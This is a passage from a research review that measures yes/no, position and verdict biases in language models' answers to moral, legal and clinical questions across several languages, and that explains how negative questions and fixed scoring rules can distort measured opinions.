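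The differences between the columns of b don't measure differences between languages either. The columns use different texts, and their "disagree" questions don't quite match. The Polish "Czy zaprzecza Pan" is closer to "Do you deny, sir", and the German "Widersprichst du" is closer to "Do you contradict". A respondent may neither agree nor deny, which would lower b. The Polish values are still positive, so the mismatch in wording can't be what made them positive, though it may have made them smaller.

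Braun's results support fairly limited conclusions. He showed that changing the answer format changes these models' answers a great deal. His counts don't support a general preference for "no", and they give some support for a preference for "yes" in four of the five models in English. Survey researchers would have expected people to prefer "yes" too, but the misread definitions make even the models' preference uncertain.

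### Moral questions in six languages

The FAR-6 battery is better suited to comparing languages, because each model answers questions about the same stories in every language and in both keyings. On plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", Huang and colleagues found the opposite lean, with b on the "no" side in all 48 combinations of eight models and six languages. The average b is −0.11, a gap of 22 points between the two keyings.

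On average across the languages, GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol lean least (−0.05 each), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (−0.07), Claude Opus 5 (−0.10), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3.5 (−0.12 each), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (−0.14) and Qwen3.8-27B (−0.19). Qwen's yes rates for two opposite questions add up to only 62%.

Each language shifts different models by different amounts, so a researcher can't measure the shift once and subtract it from every model. Predicting each of the 48 values from the average for its model and the average for its language leaves 56% of the variance unexplained. This remainder is the interaction between model and language. The published model averages imply that a typical combination differs from its predicted value by at least 0.05, which is as large as the average lean of the two GPT-6 models. Some of this will be measurement noise, especially in Korean and French,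 which have smaller sets of stories. But a single no-bias figure for German or for Qwen would still be a poor guide to how Qwen answers in German.

Huang and colleagues reversed the order of "yes" and "no" in the answer instruction in several languages, and on average it made little difference, although Mistral's answers in Korean were an exception. The order could have explained the lean because "Start with yes or no" puts "no" second, and some models tend to choose whichever option comes second. The researchers couldn't estimate the effect in German and French, where the order changed from one item to the next but never within an item.

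A more serious alternative is that some of the double noes are sincere. This could explain why the lean is larger on acceptable acts than on violations, but so could the models' firm condemnation of violations. If firmness were the whole explanation, the lean should be largest on the contested stories, where judgments are presumably least firm. It is larger on the acceptable ones, which suggests that the models sometimes declined to call a harmless act either "wrong" or "right". How much of the −0.11 this accounts for is unclear.

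The same point may help explain why these results differ from the positive values in the legal questions. Huang and colleagues change "wrong" to "right", and a model can sincerely answer no to both because an act can be neither. These double noes lower b. Braun keeps the statement and changes "agree" to "disagree". Sincere double noes should rarely arise there, because a clause either caps liability or doesn't, and misreading "disagree" raises b. The two studies also share no models, and the newer models may simply have different tendencies. Testing both kinds of reversal on the same models and texts would show which explanation matters more.

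Other evidence that the direction varies by model comes from questions with correct answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no" on the same logical tasks. The uniform lean in FAR-6 may therefore be specific to moral questions or to the eight models in the battery.

### Errors in medical notes

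One study reports that the direction in which models lean changes between languages, which is more striking than a change in how strongly they lean. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) asked 15 open models whether medical notes contained an error. They used four test sets, two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. Most notes come in pairs that differ by a single sentence, one with an error and one without, but the models saw each note separately.

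A model counts as yes-biased on a test set if its rate of answering "yes, there is an error" is at least 0.6, no-biased if the rate is below 0.4, and balanced in between. Eight of the 15 models fell into different categories on different test sets. Qwen 3-8B went from no-biased in Chinese (0.36) to yes-biased in Japanese (0.69). UltraMedical 8B, which was trained for medicine, was balanced on both English sets and no-biased in Chinese and Japanese.

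Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the bias depends on the language. Their figures can't establish this, because each language has a different test set. The table lists their rates beside the share of notes that contain an error. The averages over all 15 models are calculated from the published rates.

| Test set | Notes with an error | Average yes rate, 15 models | Qwen 3-8B | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
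| MEDEC (English) | 52% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| MedErrBench (English) | 50% | 78% | 60% | 78% |
| MedErrBench (Chinese) | 50% | 58% | 36% | 41% |
| MedRECT (Japanese) | 64% | 71% | 69% | 57% |

The Japanese column of the original comparison is the easiest to misread because 64% of the Japanese notes contain an error, so a model that made no mistakes would count as yes-biased under a threshold of 0.6. Qwen 3-8B's yes rate of 69% in Japanese is only 5 points above the true share, while its rate in Chinese is 14 points below. Relative to the true shares, the two languages therefore differ by 19 points, compared with 33 points in the raw rates.

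A model's rate of "yes" answers can also differ a great deal between two sets in the same language. Llama 3.1-70B answered "yes" to half of the notes in one English set and to 78% in the other, which would be enough to move it from balanced to yes-biased. Across all 15 models, the average gap between the English sets is 11 percentage points.

The English and Chinese parts of MedErrBench offer the best comparison between languages, because they come from one benchmark and contain equal numbers of notes with and without errors. All 15 models said "yes" less often in Chinese, by about 20 points on average, which is nearly twice the gap between the English sets. An effect of language is therefore plausible. But the two parts differ in size, so they can't be straightforward translations of each other, and the errors in one may be easier to notice or more alarming than those in the other. The prompts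 also differed, since each listed the error types specific to its test set, in that set's language.

The yes rates also don't isolate a habit of saying "yes", because the models were always asked whether a note contained an error, never whether it was free of errors. A model that tends to find errors in medical notes and a model that tends to answer "yes" to any question would produce the same figures. The bias also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and Beheshti told the models to prefer "no error" if the evidence was ambiguous, seven of the 15 went from a yes-bias to a no-bias on at least one test set. One added instruction can therefore reverse a model's bias as fully as changing both the language and the set of notes.

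These swings are probably so large because the task was too hard for most of the models. Averaged over the test sets, Qwen 3-8B flagged 56% of the notes that contained an error and 51% of those that didn't, so it could barely tell them apart. When a model performs this poorly, its leanings and the details of the prompt determine most of its answers. The same model might lean much less on notes with obvious errors, in either language.

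### Other multilingual tests

Researchers can separate the effect of a question's language from the effect of the story's language by asking about a story in a different language from the one it is written in. Welo Data, which sells data and services to AI developers, did this in *Diagnosing Performance Gaps in Causal Reasoning via Bilingual Prompting in LLMs*, using 565,632 prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. Its summary of the results for business readers, *Beyond Borders*, reports that the language of the question affected the accuracy of eight models more than the language of the story did.

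According to the same summary, models were more likely to say "no" in English when asked whether one event had caused another, even when "yes" was correct. On some of these tasks, English questions gave worse results than random guessing. A strong lean toward "no" would have that effect if most correct answers were "yes". The summary doesn't include yes rates for any language or mention reversed questions, so it is little more than a reason to look for a language effect in causal questions.

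Opinion surveys usually ask how much people agree with a statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". To test acquiescence on such a scale across languages, a study would need reversed items in every language, like those in a good personality questionnaire. Huang and colleagues' review of the closest earlier work lists two multilingual studies of questions about values, by Moore and colleagues in four languages and by Labat and colleagues in eight. Both varied the order of the answer options, and Labat and colleagues used human-translated survey items. Neither study repeated each question with the opposite term, so neither can separate a difference in views between languages from a difference in readiness to agree.

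## Preference for a word, a position or an affirmative verdict

On plain moral questions, all eight FAR-6 models lean toward "no" in all six languages. Reversing the question reveals the lean, but it can't show whether the model prefers a word, a position or a verdict. A model that answers "no" to "Was it wrong? Answer yes or no" writes the word "no", picks the option printed last, and rejects the claim. If it also answers "no" to "Was it right?", a preference for any of these would explain both answers.

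Which of these preferences a model has matters when comparing languages. A preference for the English word "no" may not extend to the German "nein". A preference for the last option could appear in any language, but the model would lean toward "yes" instead if a translator listed "no" first. A preference for rejecting claims could affect answers even when the model replies with a letter.

### The yes–no bias in moral dilemmas

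Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The researchers asked the models either to give advice or to answer as a research participant would. On dilemmas where following a moral rule conflicted with achieving a better outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

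That result alone is ambiguous, because answering "no" to a question about whether to act also means choosing inaction. In a second, preregistered study, Cheung and colleagues found that the wording influenced the models' decisions even when the physical action stayed the same. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while people did not. In the wallet story, such a model might answer "no" both to "Should he hand the wallet in?" and to "Should he keep it?"

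Huang later gave three newer models the original questions from that research, together with rewordings that name the opposite course of action. The share of question pairs that got two noes exceeded the share that got two yeses by 86 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna, all with reasoning switched off. This difference equals 100% minus what the two yes rates add up to, so b is about −0.43, −0.29 and −0.17, respectively. Luna's figure is the least certain, since its result on one unchanged pair of questions moved by 17 points between two rounds of testing.

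### Separating the word from the position

To find out what causes such figures, Huang put twenty established dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The dilemmas cover assisted dying, redistribution, and harming some people to help others. He ran most models at several reasoning settings, which gave 23 configurations and 1.35 million separate requests. The main results use 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about a vet. With so many requests, the results measure each model's answers to those 18 dilemmas precisely, but they are weak evidence of how it would answer others.

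In the basic question, Huang asks the model "Do you approve" of an action and adds "Answer only with yes or no". The reversed question replaces "approve" with "oppose" and is otherwise identical. Huang takes the share of answers that endorse the action under "approve" and subtracts the share that endorse it under "oppose". The difference, d, is twice the keying bias b and runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes").

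He then repeats both questions with the answers printed in the other order, as "no or yes". Each order has its own contrast, and combining the two gives

position effect = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

word effect = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

A positive position effect means a preference for the first option, and a positive word effect means a preference for "yes". The two effects add up to the contrast when "yes" is listed first, which is what a researcher would find by reversing only the question.

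A respondent that always picks the last option answers "no" to both questions when offered "yes or no". It therefore endorses the action 0% of the time under "approve" and 100% under "oppose", and d is −1. When offered "no or yes", it answers "yes" to both, and d is +1. Half the difference between the contrasts is −1 and half their sum is 0, which correctly identifies a pure position effect. The table compares this respondent with two others.

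| The respondent always picks | d, "yes" first | d, "no" first | Position effect | Word effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the last option | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| the word "no" | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| the negative verdict | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

When "yes" is listed first, a respondent that prefers the first option, one that prefers the word "yes" and one that prefers an affirmative verdict all give the same answer. Changing the order identifies the respondent that prefers the first option, but the other two still answer alike because "no" always expresses the negative verdict. The measured effect of the word therefore includes any preference for a verdict.

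The position and word effects are on the same doubled scale as d. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning has the largest contrast in the study, −0.91, or a b of about −0.45. Its yes rates for the two opposite questions add up to 9%. The contrast is the sum of a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21, so most of the lean toward "no" remains when the order changes.

The total is more certain than its division between word and position. Only 43% of the planned question sets produced a usable answer in every version. Nearly all replies were usable when "yes" came first, but when "no" came first, 44% of replies to "oppose" questions and 27% of replies to "approve" questions were unusable. The division would change if the missing answers would have differed from the rest.

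### Replacing yes and no with letters

The next step is to remove "yes" and "no" from the reply. Huang asks whether the model approves of the action and tells it to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. He varies whether the question uses "approve" or "oppose", which letter means yes, and which answer the instruction lists first. This makes eight versions of each question.

Each affirmative answer scores +1 and each negative answer scores −1, and the eight versions are averaged. A model that always picks A gets +1 in the four versions where A means yes and −1 in the other four, so its average is 0. A model that always picks the first option also averages 0, as does one that judges consistently, since a model that affirms "approve" will deny "oppose". A nonzero average is therefore verdict attachment, a preference for giving the affirmative or the negative verdict regardless of the letter, the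 position or the direction of the question.

Models can strongly favour an option letter regardless of what it stands for, so tests have to vary the letters' meanings. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the option names from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral answers. In Huang's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 without reasoning both favoured B, with effects of −0.40 and −0.32.

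The table gives the results for the eight models he tested with reasoning off. He ran the two Gemini models only at a high reasoning setting.

| Model | Contrast, "yes" first | Position effect | Word effect | Verdict attachment, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.09 | −0.23 | +0.05 |
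| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | −0.04 | +0.11 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are opposite cases. Sonnet 4.5 nearly always says "no". When it answers in letters instead, it shows no clear preference for either verdict, although only 11 dilemmas gave enough usable answers to measure this. It seems to favour the word "no" rather than rejection itself. Braun suspected such a preference in the answers to his legal questions, but the evidence was weak.

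Luna looks almost unbiased on the yes/no questions, but with letters it gives the affirmative verdict 71% of the time, averaged over "approve" and "oppose". Its verdict attachment is +0.42 (equivalent to b = +0.21), the largest in the study. The 95% interval runs from +0.27 to +0.58, so chance variation between dilemmas is unlikely to explain the effect.

After correcting for the number of effects he tested and ignoring any of 0.05 or less, Huang found at least one of these biases in 20 of the 23 configurations. The direction of a model's bias can change with the answer format. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the last option when answering yes or no (−0.13) and the first when answering with plus or minus signs (+0.13). Claude Sonnet 5's verdict attachment was +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with the digits 1 and 2, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs. Luna's stayed between +0.38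 and +0.42 in all three formats.

### Can a yes/no test hide verdict attachment?

The yes/no test can detect verdict attachment but can't distinguish it from a preference for the word "yes". A respondent who always gave the affirmative verdict would say "yes" to both the original question and its reversal, and so have a word effect of +1. Huang is therefore not quite right to conclude that changing the order of the answers and reversing the question can't expose verdict attachment because "yes" is the affirmative verdict in every version.

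A large attachment can therefore occur alongside a word effect near zero in two ways. Either a preference for the word "no" cancels it, or it arises only when the model answers with letters or other substitutes for yes and no. In the second case, the instruction still says that A stands for yes, so a model may favor whichever letter appears beside "yes".

In another test that helps decide between these explanations, Huang kept the questions in English but replaced the letters with the Chinese words for yes and no. The words had their normal meanings in half the versions and were swapped in the other half, so that the Chinese "no" stood for yes. This separates a preference for the Chinese word from a preference for the verdict. Adding the two effects gives the model's lean when the words have their normal meanings, which can be compared with the word effect for English "yes" and "no". The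 sums below use unrounded figures.

| Model, reasoning off | English word effect | Chinese: verdict attachment | Chinese: preference for the "yes" word | Chinese: lean with normal meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.70 | +0.11 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.24 | −0.26 |
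| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.11 | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.03 | +0.19 | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.21 | −0.28 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.03 | +0.36 | +0.02 | +0.38 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini fit the first explanation. They favour the affirmative verdict and the word for "no" by similar amounts, so the two preferences nearly cancel when the words have their normal meanings. This could also explain why both models look unbiased in English.

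Luna has no comparable preference for "no". It leans strongly toward yes with normally used Chinese words and not at all with English ones. This lean seems to depend on translating the answer into another set of labels. The comparison is imperfect because the English word effect is an average over twelve pairs of wordings, while the Chinese test uses only one pair.

Luna's attachment also depended on how Huang reversed the question. When he named the opposite course of action, as in research on yes–no bias, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", the attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with digits. Neither lower figure is clearly different from zero. Luna's word effect on the yes/no questions went from −0.03 to −0.29, so an ordinary yes/no test with this kind of reversal would have shown a bias.

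The word effects of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more negative under the new wording, at −0.58 and −0.85. Perhaps some of the extra "no" answers reflect a judgment of the action rather than a preference for the word, since both courses of action in a dilemma are bad and a model may reject each one more readily when the question names it directly. Huang accepts in the supplement that the +0.42 applies to the approve/oppose questions and not to Luna in general.

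### What carries over between languages

Limited evidence from Chinese answer words suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no" extends beyond English. The model picked the Chinese "no" in about 86% of its usable replies, even though the word meant yes in half the versions. This figure covers only eight dilemmas because many replies were unusable. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured "no" in English but had almost no preference between the Chinese words. A model can therefore appear biased or unbiased depending on the language of the answer words, even when the question stays in English.

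Huang tested German and French answer words less fully. He swapped their meanings and order but didn't reverse the question, so those tests can't isolate a preference for one verdict. His rule for reading replies was case-sensitive and missed about 1,800 answers, nearly all of them in German or French. Recovering them didn't change his general finding that models have stronger preferences between real words for yes and no than between arbitrary labels. In a side test of Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model from NVIDIA, whether the model preferred the word for yes or the word for no depended on the language.

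These tests don't show how a model answers a question written in Chinese, German or French. In a German questionnaire, the story, question and answer words would normally all be in German, and any of them might affect the reply.

FAR-6 uses questions in six languages. Huang and colleagues measure two other tendencies in how models choose between its lettered statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did".

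The first habit is a preference for the statement listed second. Models pick it about 55% of the time, which gives an average preference of +0.05, measured as half the difference between the shares choosing the second and first statements. This preference depends more on the model, and less on the particular combination of model and language, than the lean toward "no" does. Position effects can change direction with the answer format, as they did in Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it wouldn't be safe to correct a model's yes/no answers by subtracting this preference.

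The second habit is a preference for the statement that repeats the question's term, such as "I oppose" after a question with "oppose". It averages +0.08, or about 58% of choices if the scale is the same, and is positive in all 48 combinations of model and language. Changing the order of the statements doesn't remove it, so a survey that always asked "Do you oppose...?" would overstate opposition even if it varied their order perfectly.

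Huang and colleagues describe this preference as an echo of the question's wording. But the statement with the named term is also the affirmative answer, so the preference could equally be for the affirmative verdict. The preference falls to about zero after negative questions such as "Wasn't it wrong?", even though they still contain the term. If the models were simply repeating the word, they would presumably do so after negative questions too, so echoing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

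The same models lean toward affirming the named term when they choose between two statements (+0.08) but toward denying it when they answer yes or no (−0.11). A preference for the word "no" would produce this reversal. So would sincere answers of "no" to both questions in a pair, which are impossible when the model has to choose one of the two statements.

Neither study separated a preference for a word from a preference for a verdict in any language other than English. Researchers could do this by asking about the FAR-6 stories in each language, using neutral labels in place of its words for yes and no, and varying the labels' meanings, their order and the direction of the question.

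## Negative questions, where yes can mean opposite things

Counting "yes" as a vote for the term that a question names works for "Was it wrong?", but it can fail when the question contains a negation. Someone who disapproves of what a woman did can answer "Do you not agree with what she did?" with "No, I don't agree" or "Yes, I don't agree". The second may sound odd in English, but its equivalent is ordinary in Japanese. Someone who approves can likewise say "Yes, I agree" or "No, I agree".

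| Reply | Opinion | Mapping | What a fixed rule records |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I agree" | agrees | polarity | agrees |
| "No, I don't agree" | doesn't agree | polarity | doesn't agree |
| "Yes, I don't agree" | doesn't agree | truth | agrees |
| "No, I agree" | agrees | truth | doesn't agree |

In the polarity mapping, "yes" affirms the term named in the question, here "agree", as if the "not" weren't there. In the truth mapping, "yes" confirms the negated statement, here "I do not agree". The last column shows the result of always taking "yes" to affirm the named term, which is correct for polarity replies and backwards for every truth reply. Huang and colleagues found all four combinations among the FAR-6 models' replies to this question.

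### How people answer

Linguists have long sorted languages by these two mappings. Holmberg's *How to answer negative questions* describes one group of languages in which people answer "yes" to confirm the negative and another in which they answer "no". In his *How to answer a negative question*, a Japanese speaker who isn't tired answers "Are you not tired?" with "un" (yes), while a Swedish speaker says "nej" (no). When the question is "Does he not drink coffee?" and he does, the answer is "uun" (no) in Japanese and "yes" in English. Holmberg's 2016 book draws on data from 136 languages, according to his *Answers to polarity questions* (2018), a message to a linguists' mailing list.

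In their review of the linguistic literature, Huang and colleagues describe cases in Japanese, Mandarin and Korean that complicate this division. Susumu Kuno wrote in his 1973 grammar of Japanese that "hai" (yes) confirms the negative after a neutral negative question, but he treated questions that expect a positive answer separately. In Jianming Lu's 2002 account of Mandarin, the choice between "yes" and "no" depends on how the answerer's opinion compares with the polarity of the question's main point. Later experiments found that Mandarin speakers who contradict a negative may also rely on the rest of the sentence, intonation and gesture. In Korean, context affects whether "yes" or "no" sounds acceptable with the sentence that follows it.

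German and French each have a third answer word, "doch" and "si", for rejecting a negative. A German speaker who agrees can therefore answer "Do you not agree?" with "doch" without ambiguity. Neither language has a matching word for confirming the negative, so that answer can still be ambiguous.

Claus, Meijer and colleagues (2017), in *Puzzling response particles*, tested how German speakers confirm a negative. They had 48 students rate replies to statements such as "The gardener hasn't sown the lawn yet" on a scale from 1 to 7. When the reply went on to confirm that he hadn't, "ja" had a median rating of 6 or 7, depending on the context, and "nein" had a median of 5. Individually, 31 students preferred "ja", 11 preferred "nein" and 6 rated them equally. Region, age and gender didn't explain these preferences. A second group of 24 rated the words without a following sentence, and split 17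 to 7 in favour of "ja".

These experiments used statements because negative questions add an ambiguity, but the options after a question seem to be the same. The slides *Response Particles* (Claus and colleagues, 2017) list both "ja" and "nein" as possible confirmations of "Does Bill not smoke?". A rule that treats every "ja" as affirming the named term would therefore misread many German speakers, some more than others.

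English speakers also use both "yes" and "no" to give the same answer to a negative question. Goodhue and Wagner, in *Intonation, yes and no*, discuss an explanation by the linguist Manfred Krifka. In his account, "Is Jane coming?" introduces one claim, that she is coming. "Is Jane not coming?" introduces two, that she is coming and that she isn't. "Yes" affirms whichever claim it refers to, and "no" denies it, so either word can mean that she is coming or that she isn't.

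The position of the negation matters a great deal. In American English, "yes" in answer to "Isn't Jane coming?" means only that she is coming, and "no" means only that she isn't. The question suggests that the speaker thought she was coming. "Is Jane not coming?" makes sense only when something in the situation suggests that she isn't, such as Jane sitting at her desk after the meeting has started.

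Goodhue and Wagner had 23 English speakers read out replies to questions such as "Are you not coming to the presentation?" and rate how natural the replies were. The speakers rated "Yes, I'm coming" and "No, I'm coming" about equally natural. For the negative answer, they preferred "No, I'm not" to "Yes, I'm not", though most found the latter only somewhat worse.

In a listening experiment, 25 people took a one-word reply of "yes" to mean "I'm coming" in 53% of trials, and "no" to mean it in 30%. Intonation helped them more than the choice of word did. When the speaker used a melody that English speakers use for contradicting, listeners heard "I'm coming" 65% of the time, compared with 26% for an ordinary falling tone. *Prosody and gesture in the interpretation of yes-answers to negative yes/no-questions* (2015) reports a similar result for Catalan, where "yes" could assert either the positive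 or the negative claim, and intonation and gesture guided the listener. Readers of a language model's written "yes" don't have intonation or gesture to guide them.

The preceding conversation affected people's answers less than Krifka's account predicts. He expected German speakers confirming a negative sentence to prefer "ja" if other negative sentences came before it, and "nein" otherwise. Claus and colleagues, including Krifka, found that speakers preferred "ja" in both cases. Goodhue and Wagner ran a similar test in English and also found that the preceding sentence didn't change people's preferences.

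### Reading the same reply twice

When a model answers a negative question, its opening yes or no can be ambiguous, but the rest of the answer makes the meaning clear. In one part of FAR-6, models had to start with yes or no and then complete the sentence, so Huang and colleagues could compare the fixed rule's interpretation of the first word with the judge model's interpretation of the whole sentence.

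Averaged over the 48 combinations of model and language, the two readings conflicted on 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The three stronger judges, all Claude models, reviewed a sample of these conflicts. They agreed with the reading of the sentence in 93–96% of cases after negative questions but in only about half after plain ones. If those rates hold beyond the sample, real conflicts make up somewhat under 2% of replies to plain questions and about 29–30% of replies to negative ones, so the gap remains about 28 percentage points.

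The reviewing models come from the same company as the original judge and might make the same mistakes. GPT-6 astra, from OpenAI, also checked 47 conflicts after negative questions and agreed with the original judge on 44. Humans have checked little of this material.

Huang and colleagues compared judgment profiles to see whether the conflicts affect a model's measured opinions. A profile lists one model's judgment scores for all the stories in one language, from one form of question and one way of reading the answer. The table gives the median correlation between pairs of profiles and the average difference per story on the scale from 0 to 1.

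| Profiles compared | Correlation | Difference per story |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question: opening word and sentence of the same reply | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Negative question: opening word and sentence of the same reply | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Negative question: sentence after a yes/no opening, and free answer | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Free answers to negative and plain questions | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The models' judgments barely changed when the question became negative. They expressed much the same opinions in their free answers and in the sentences that followed a required "yes" or "no". Only the "yes" or "no" itself stopped matching the judgment. Answers given as lettered statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did", also stayed consistent, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two forms of question. Negation did make the models slightly less consistent when they answered the same prompt three times in free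 sentences, with verdicts differing on 4.0% of negative questions and 2.5% of plain ones.

Negative questions can severely distort results based on a reply's opening word. The median correlation between the opening-word profiles for plain and negative questions is 0.73, but in about a tenth of the combinations it is −0.16 or lower. A researcher who scored those replies by their opening words would conclude that the model had roughly abandoned its ranking of the stories, or even begun to reverse it.

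English-speaking raters had scored many of the stories for wrongness. Scores from opening words have an average correlation with these ratings of 0.60 for plain questions but only 0.25 for negative ones, while scores from free sentences average 0.63 for both. The ratings come from one culture, so they can't show whether a model is right or wrong in Korean. But such a large drop for opening words, with no change for free sentences, also suggests that the problem is in how opening words are scored.

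### Construction matters as well as language

Huang and colleagues tested whether researchers could look up each language's mapping and adjust the rule to match. They calculated the polarity share, the proportion of replies whose opening word and sentence fit the polarity mapping. A share of 1 means the model always used that mapping, and a share of 0 means it always used the truth mapping. They sorted the negative questions into three groups before looking at the results. The table shows each group's average share across the eight models, with an English example.

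| Question | English | French | German | Japanese | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.58 | – | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| "Do you not oppose it?" | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

A single setting for each language would not work. In English, supposedly a polarity language, the models use the polarity mapping for "Don't you think" and "Wasn't it", but mostly use the truth mapping for "Do you not agree" and "Do you not oppose". Japanese is the standard example of a truth language, yet its polarity share for "Don't you think" is 0.80. In Chinese, the polarity share falls from 0.96 to 0.21 between the first two rows.

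The first row makes sense if a leading question works as a suggestion. "Don't you think it was wrong?" implies that the questioner thinks it was, and "yes" accepts that suggestion in every language tested. Kuno treats Japanese questions that expect a positive answer separately, which fits this explanation. Braun's "Don't you agree" questions are also leading, so their ambiguity in English may be a smaller problem than it seems.

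The English contrast between the second and third rows resembles the one between "Isn't Jane coming?" and "Is Jane not coming?" The contrast between languages in the second row is harder to interpret because the questions differ in grammar. English puts a contracted "wasn't" at the front, while Chinese and Korean negate the word for "wrong" or "right" directly. Some of the fall from 0.97 to 0.21 could therefore come from the position of the negation rather than the language. Similarly, the Chinese questions in the third row contain "nándào", an adverb that makes a question rhetorical, and the English ones have no equivalent. The Korean and French figures are also less certain because no native speaker reviewed the questions or stories in those languages.

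The overall disagreement rate of 31.3% therefore depends on which questions FAR-6 includes. In English, the rate would be about 1% if every question used "Don't you think" and about 78% if every question used "Do you not agree" or similar phrasings.

A share near one half is also ambiguous, because a model that opens every reply with "no" can have a polarity share of 0.5 without following either mapping. Asked "Do you not oppose it?" about an act it opposes, it answers "No, I oppose it", which fits the truth mapping. Asked "Do you not support it?" about the same act, it answers "No, I don't support it", which fits the polarity mapping. Some of the middling values in the table may partly reflect habits like this. The very low ones can't come from such a habit alone, because the questions name both terms about equally often.

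High shares can mislead in a different way, because a model that overlooks the "not" and answers the plain question will give the same answers as one that follows the polarity mapping. Some systems may well overlook negations. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) examines models that return a decision and a probability instead of text. Adding "Is it false that" to the front of a yes/no question should reverse the answer, but the probability hardly moved, so the answer was backwards on about 98% of items for one model. An explicit instruction to watch the question's polarity didn't help.

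Those errors don't come from an answering convention, since "yes" to "Is it false that the request is authorized?" has only one reasonable meaning. The FAR-6 models clearly process the negation in some constructions, or they couldn't have produced so many truth replies to "Do you not agree". For "Don't you think", a share of 0.99 can't show whether they processed the negation.

Averages over models hide large differences, even between models from the same company. On the English "Do you not" questions, the share ranges from 0.01 for one model to 0.50 for another. On one Japanese wording, "hantai shinai n desu ka" ("Do you not oppose?"), Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B favour the polarity mapping, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral Medium 3.5 favour the truth mapping. A researcher who scored "hai" by the textbook rule for Japanese would get mostly correct scores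 for Haiku and mostly wrong ones for Opus.

Nobody has put the FAR-6 questions to human speakers, so whether the models answer as people do is an open question. In Goodhue and Wagner's listening experiment, people's interpretations fitted the polarity mapping about 62% of the time, averaged over "yes" and "no", far above the models' 0.22. But those people were interpreting a spoken word about a meeting, while the models were writing moral judgments. People would also find a question like "Do you not agree?" a little odd if nothing had suggested that they disagreed. Huang and colleagues collected examples from films, parliaments and everyday conversation as background, but the samples are small and uneven.

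### How a scoring rule produces a false opinion or bias

The polarity share makes it possible to estimate what a fixed rule does to the results. Let s be the judgment score according to the sentences, b the keying bias according to the sentences, and π the polarity share. Suppose, for simplicity, that π is the same for both wordings and for both answers. The rule reads a share π of the replies correctly and reverses the rest, so it reports

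s′ = πs + (1 − π)(1 − s)

b′ = (2π − 1)b

If a model opposes an act in 80% of its replies in English, French and Chinese, the rule gives a different result for each language. With the average polarity shares for the "Do you not oppose it?" group, it gives 67% opposition in French, where π is 0.78, and 33% in English, where π is 0.22. The model appears to condemn the act in French and accept it in English, although its opinion is the same in both. In Chinese, where π is 0.47, the rule gives 48%, and it would give something close to 50% for any other judgment too, so the model would seem to have no moral opinions in Chinese.

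Averaging over both wordings removes a simple habit of saying yes, but it doesn't help here. Each wording gives a reversed answer, so the average is reversed too.

The formula for b′ shows how the apparent bias can change sign. A model with a b of −0.11 and a π of 0.22 has a b′ of about +0.06. For example, a model may neither oppose nor support a harmless act. It answers "no" to both "Do you oppose it?" and "Do you support it?", which counts as a lean toward "no". Under the truth mapping, it answers the negative versions with "Yes, I don't oppose it" and "Yes, I don't support it". This counts as a lean toward "yes", even though the model is no more inclined to agree than before.

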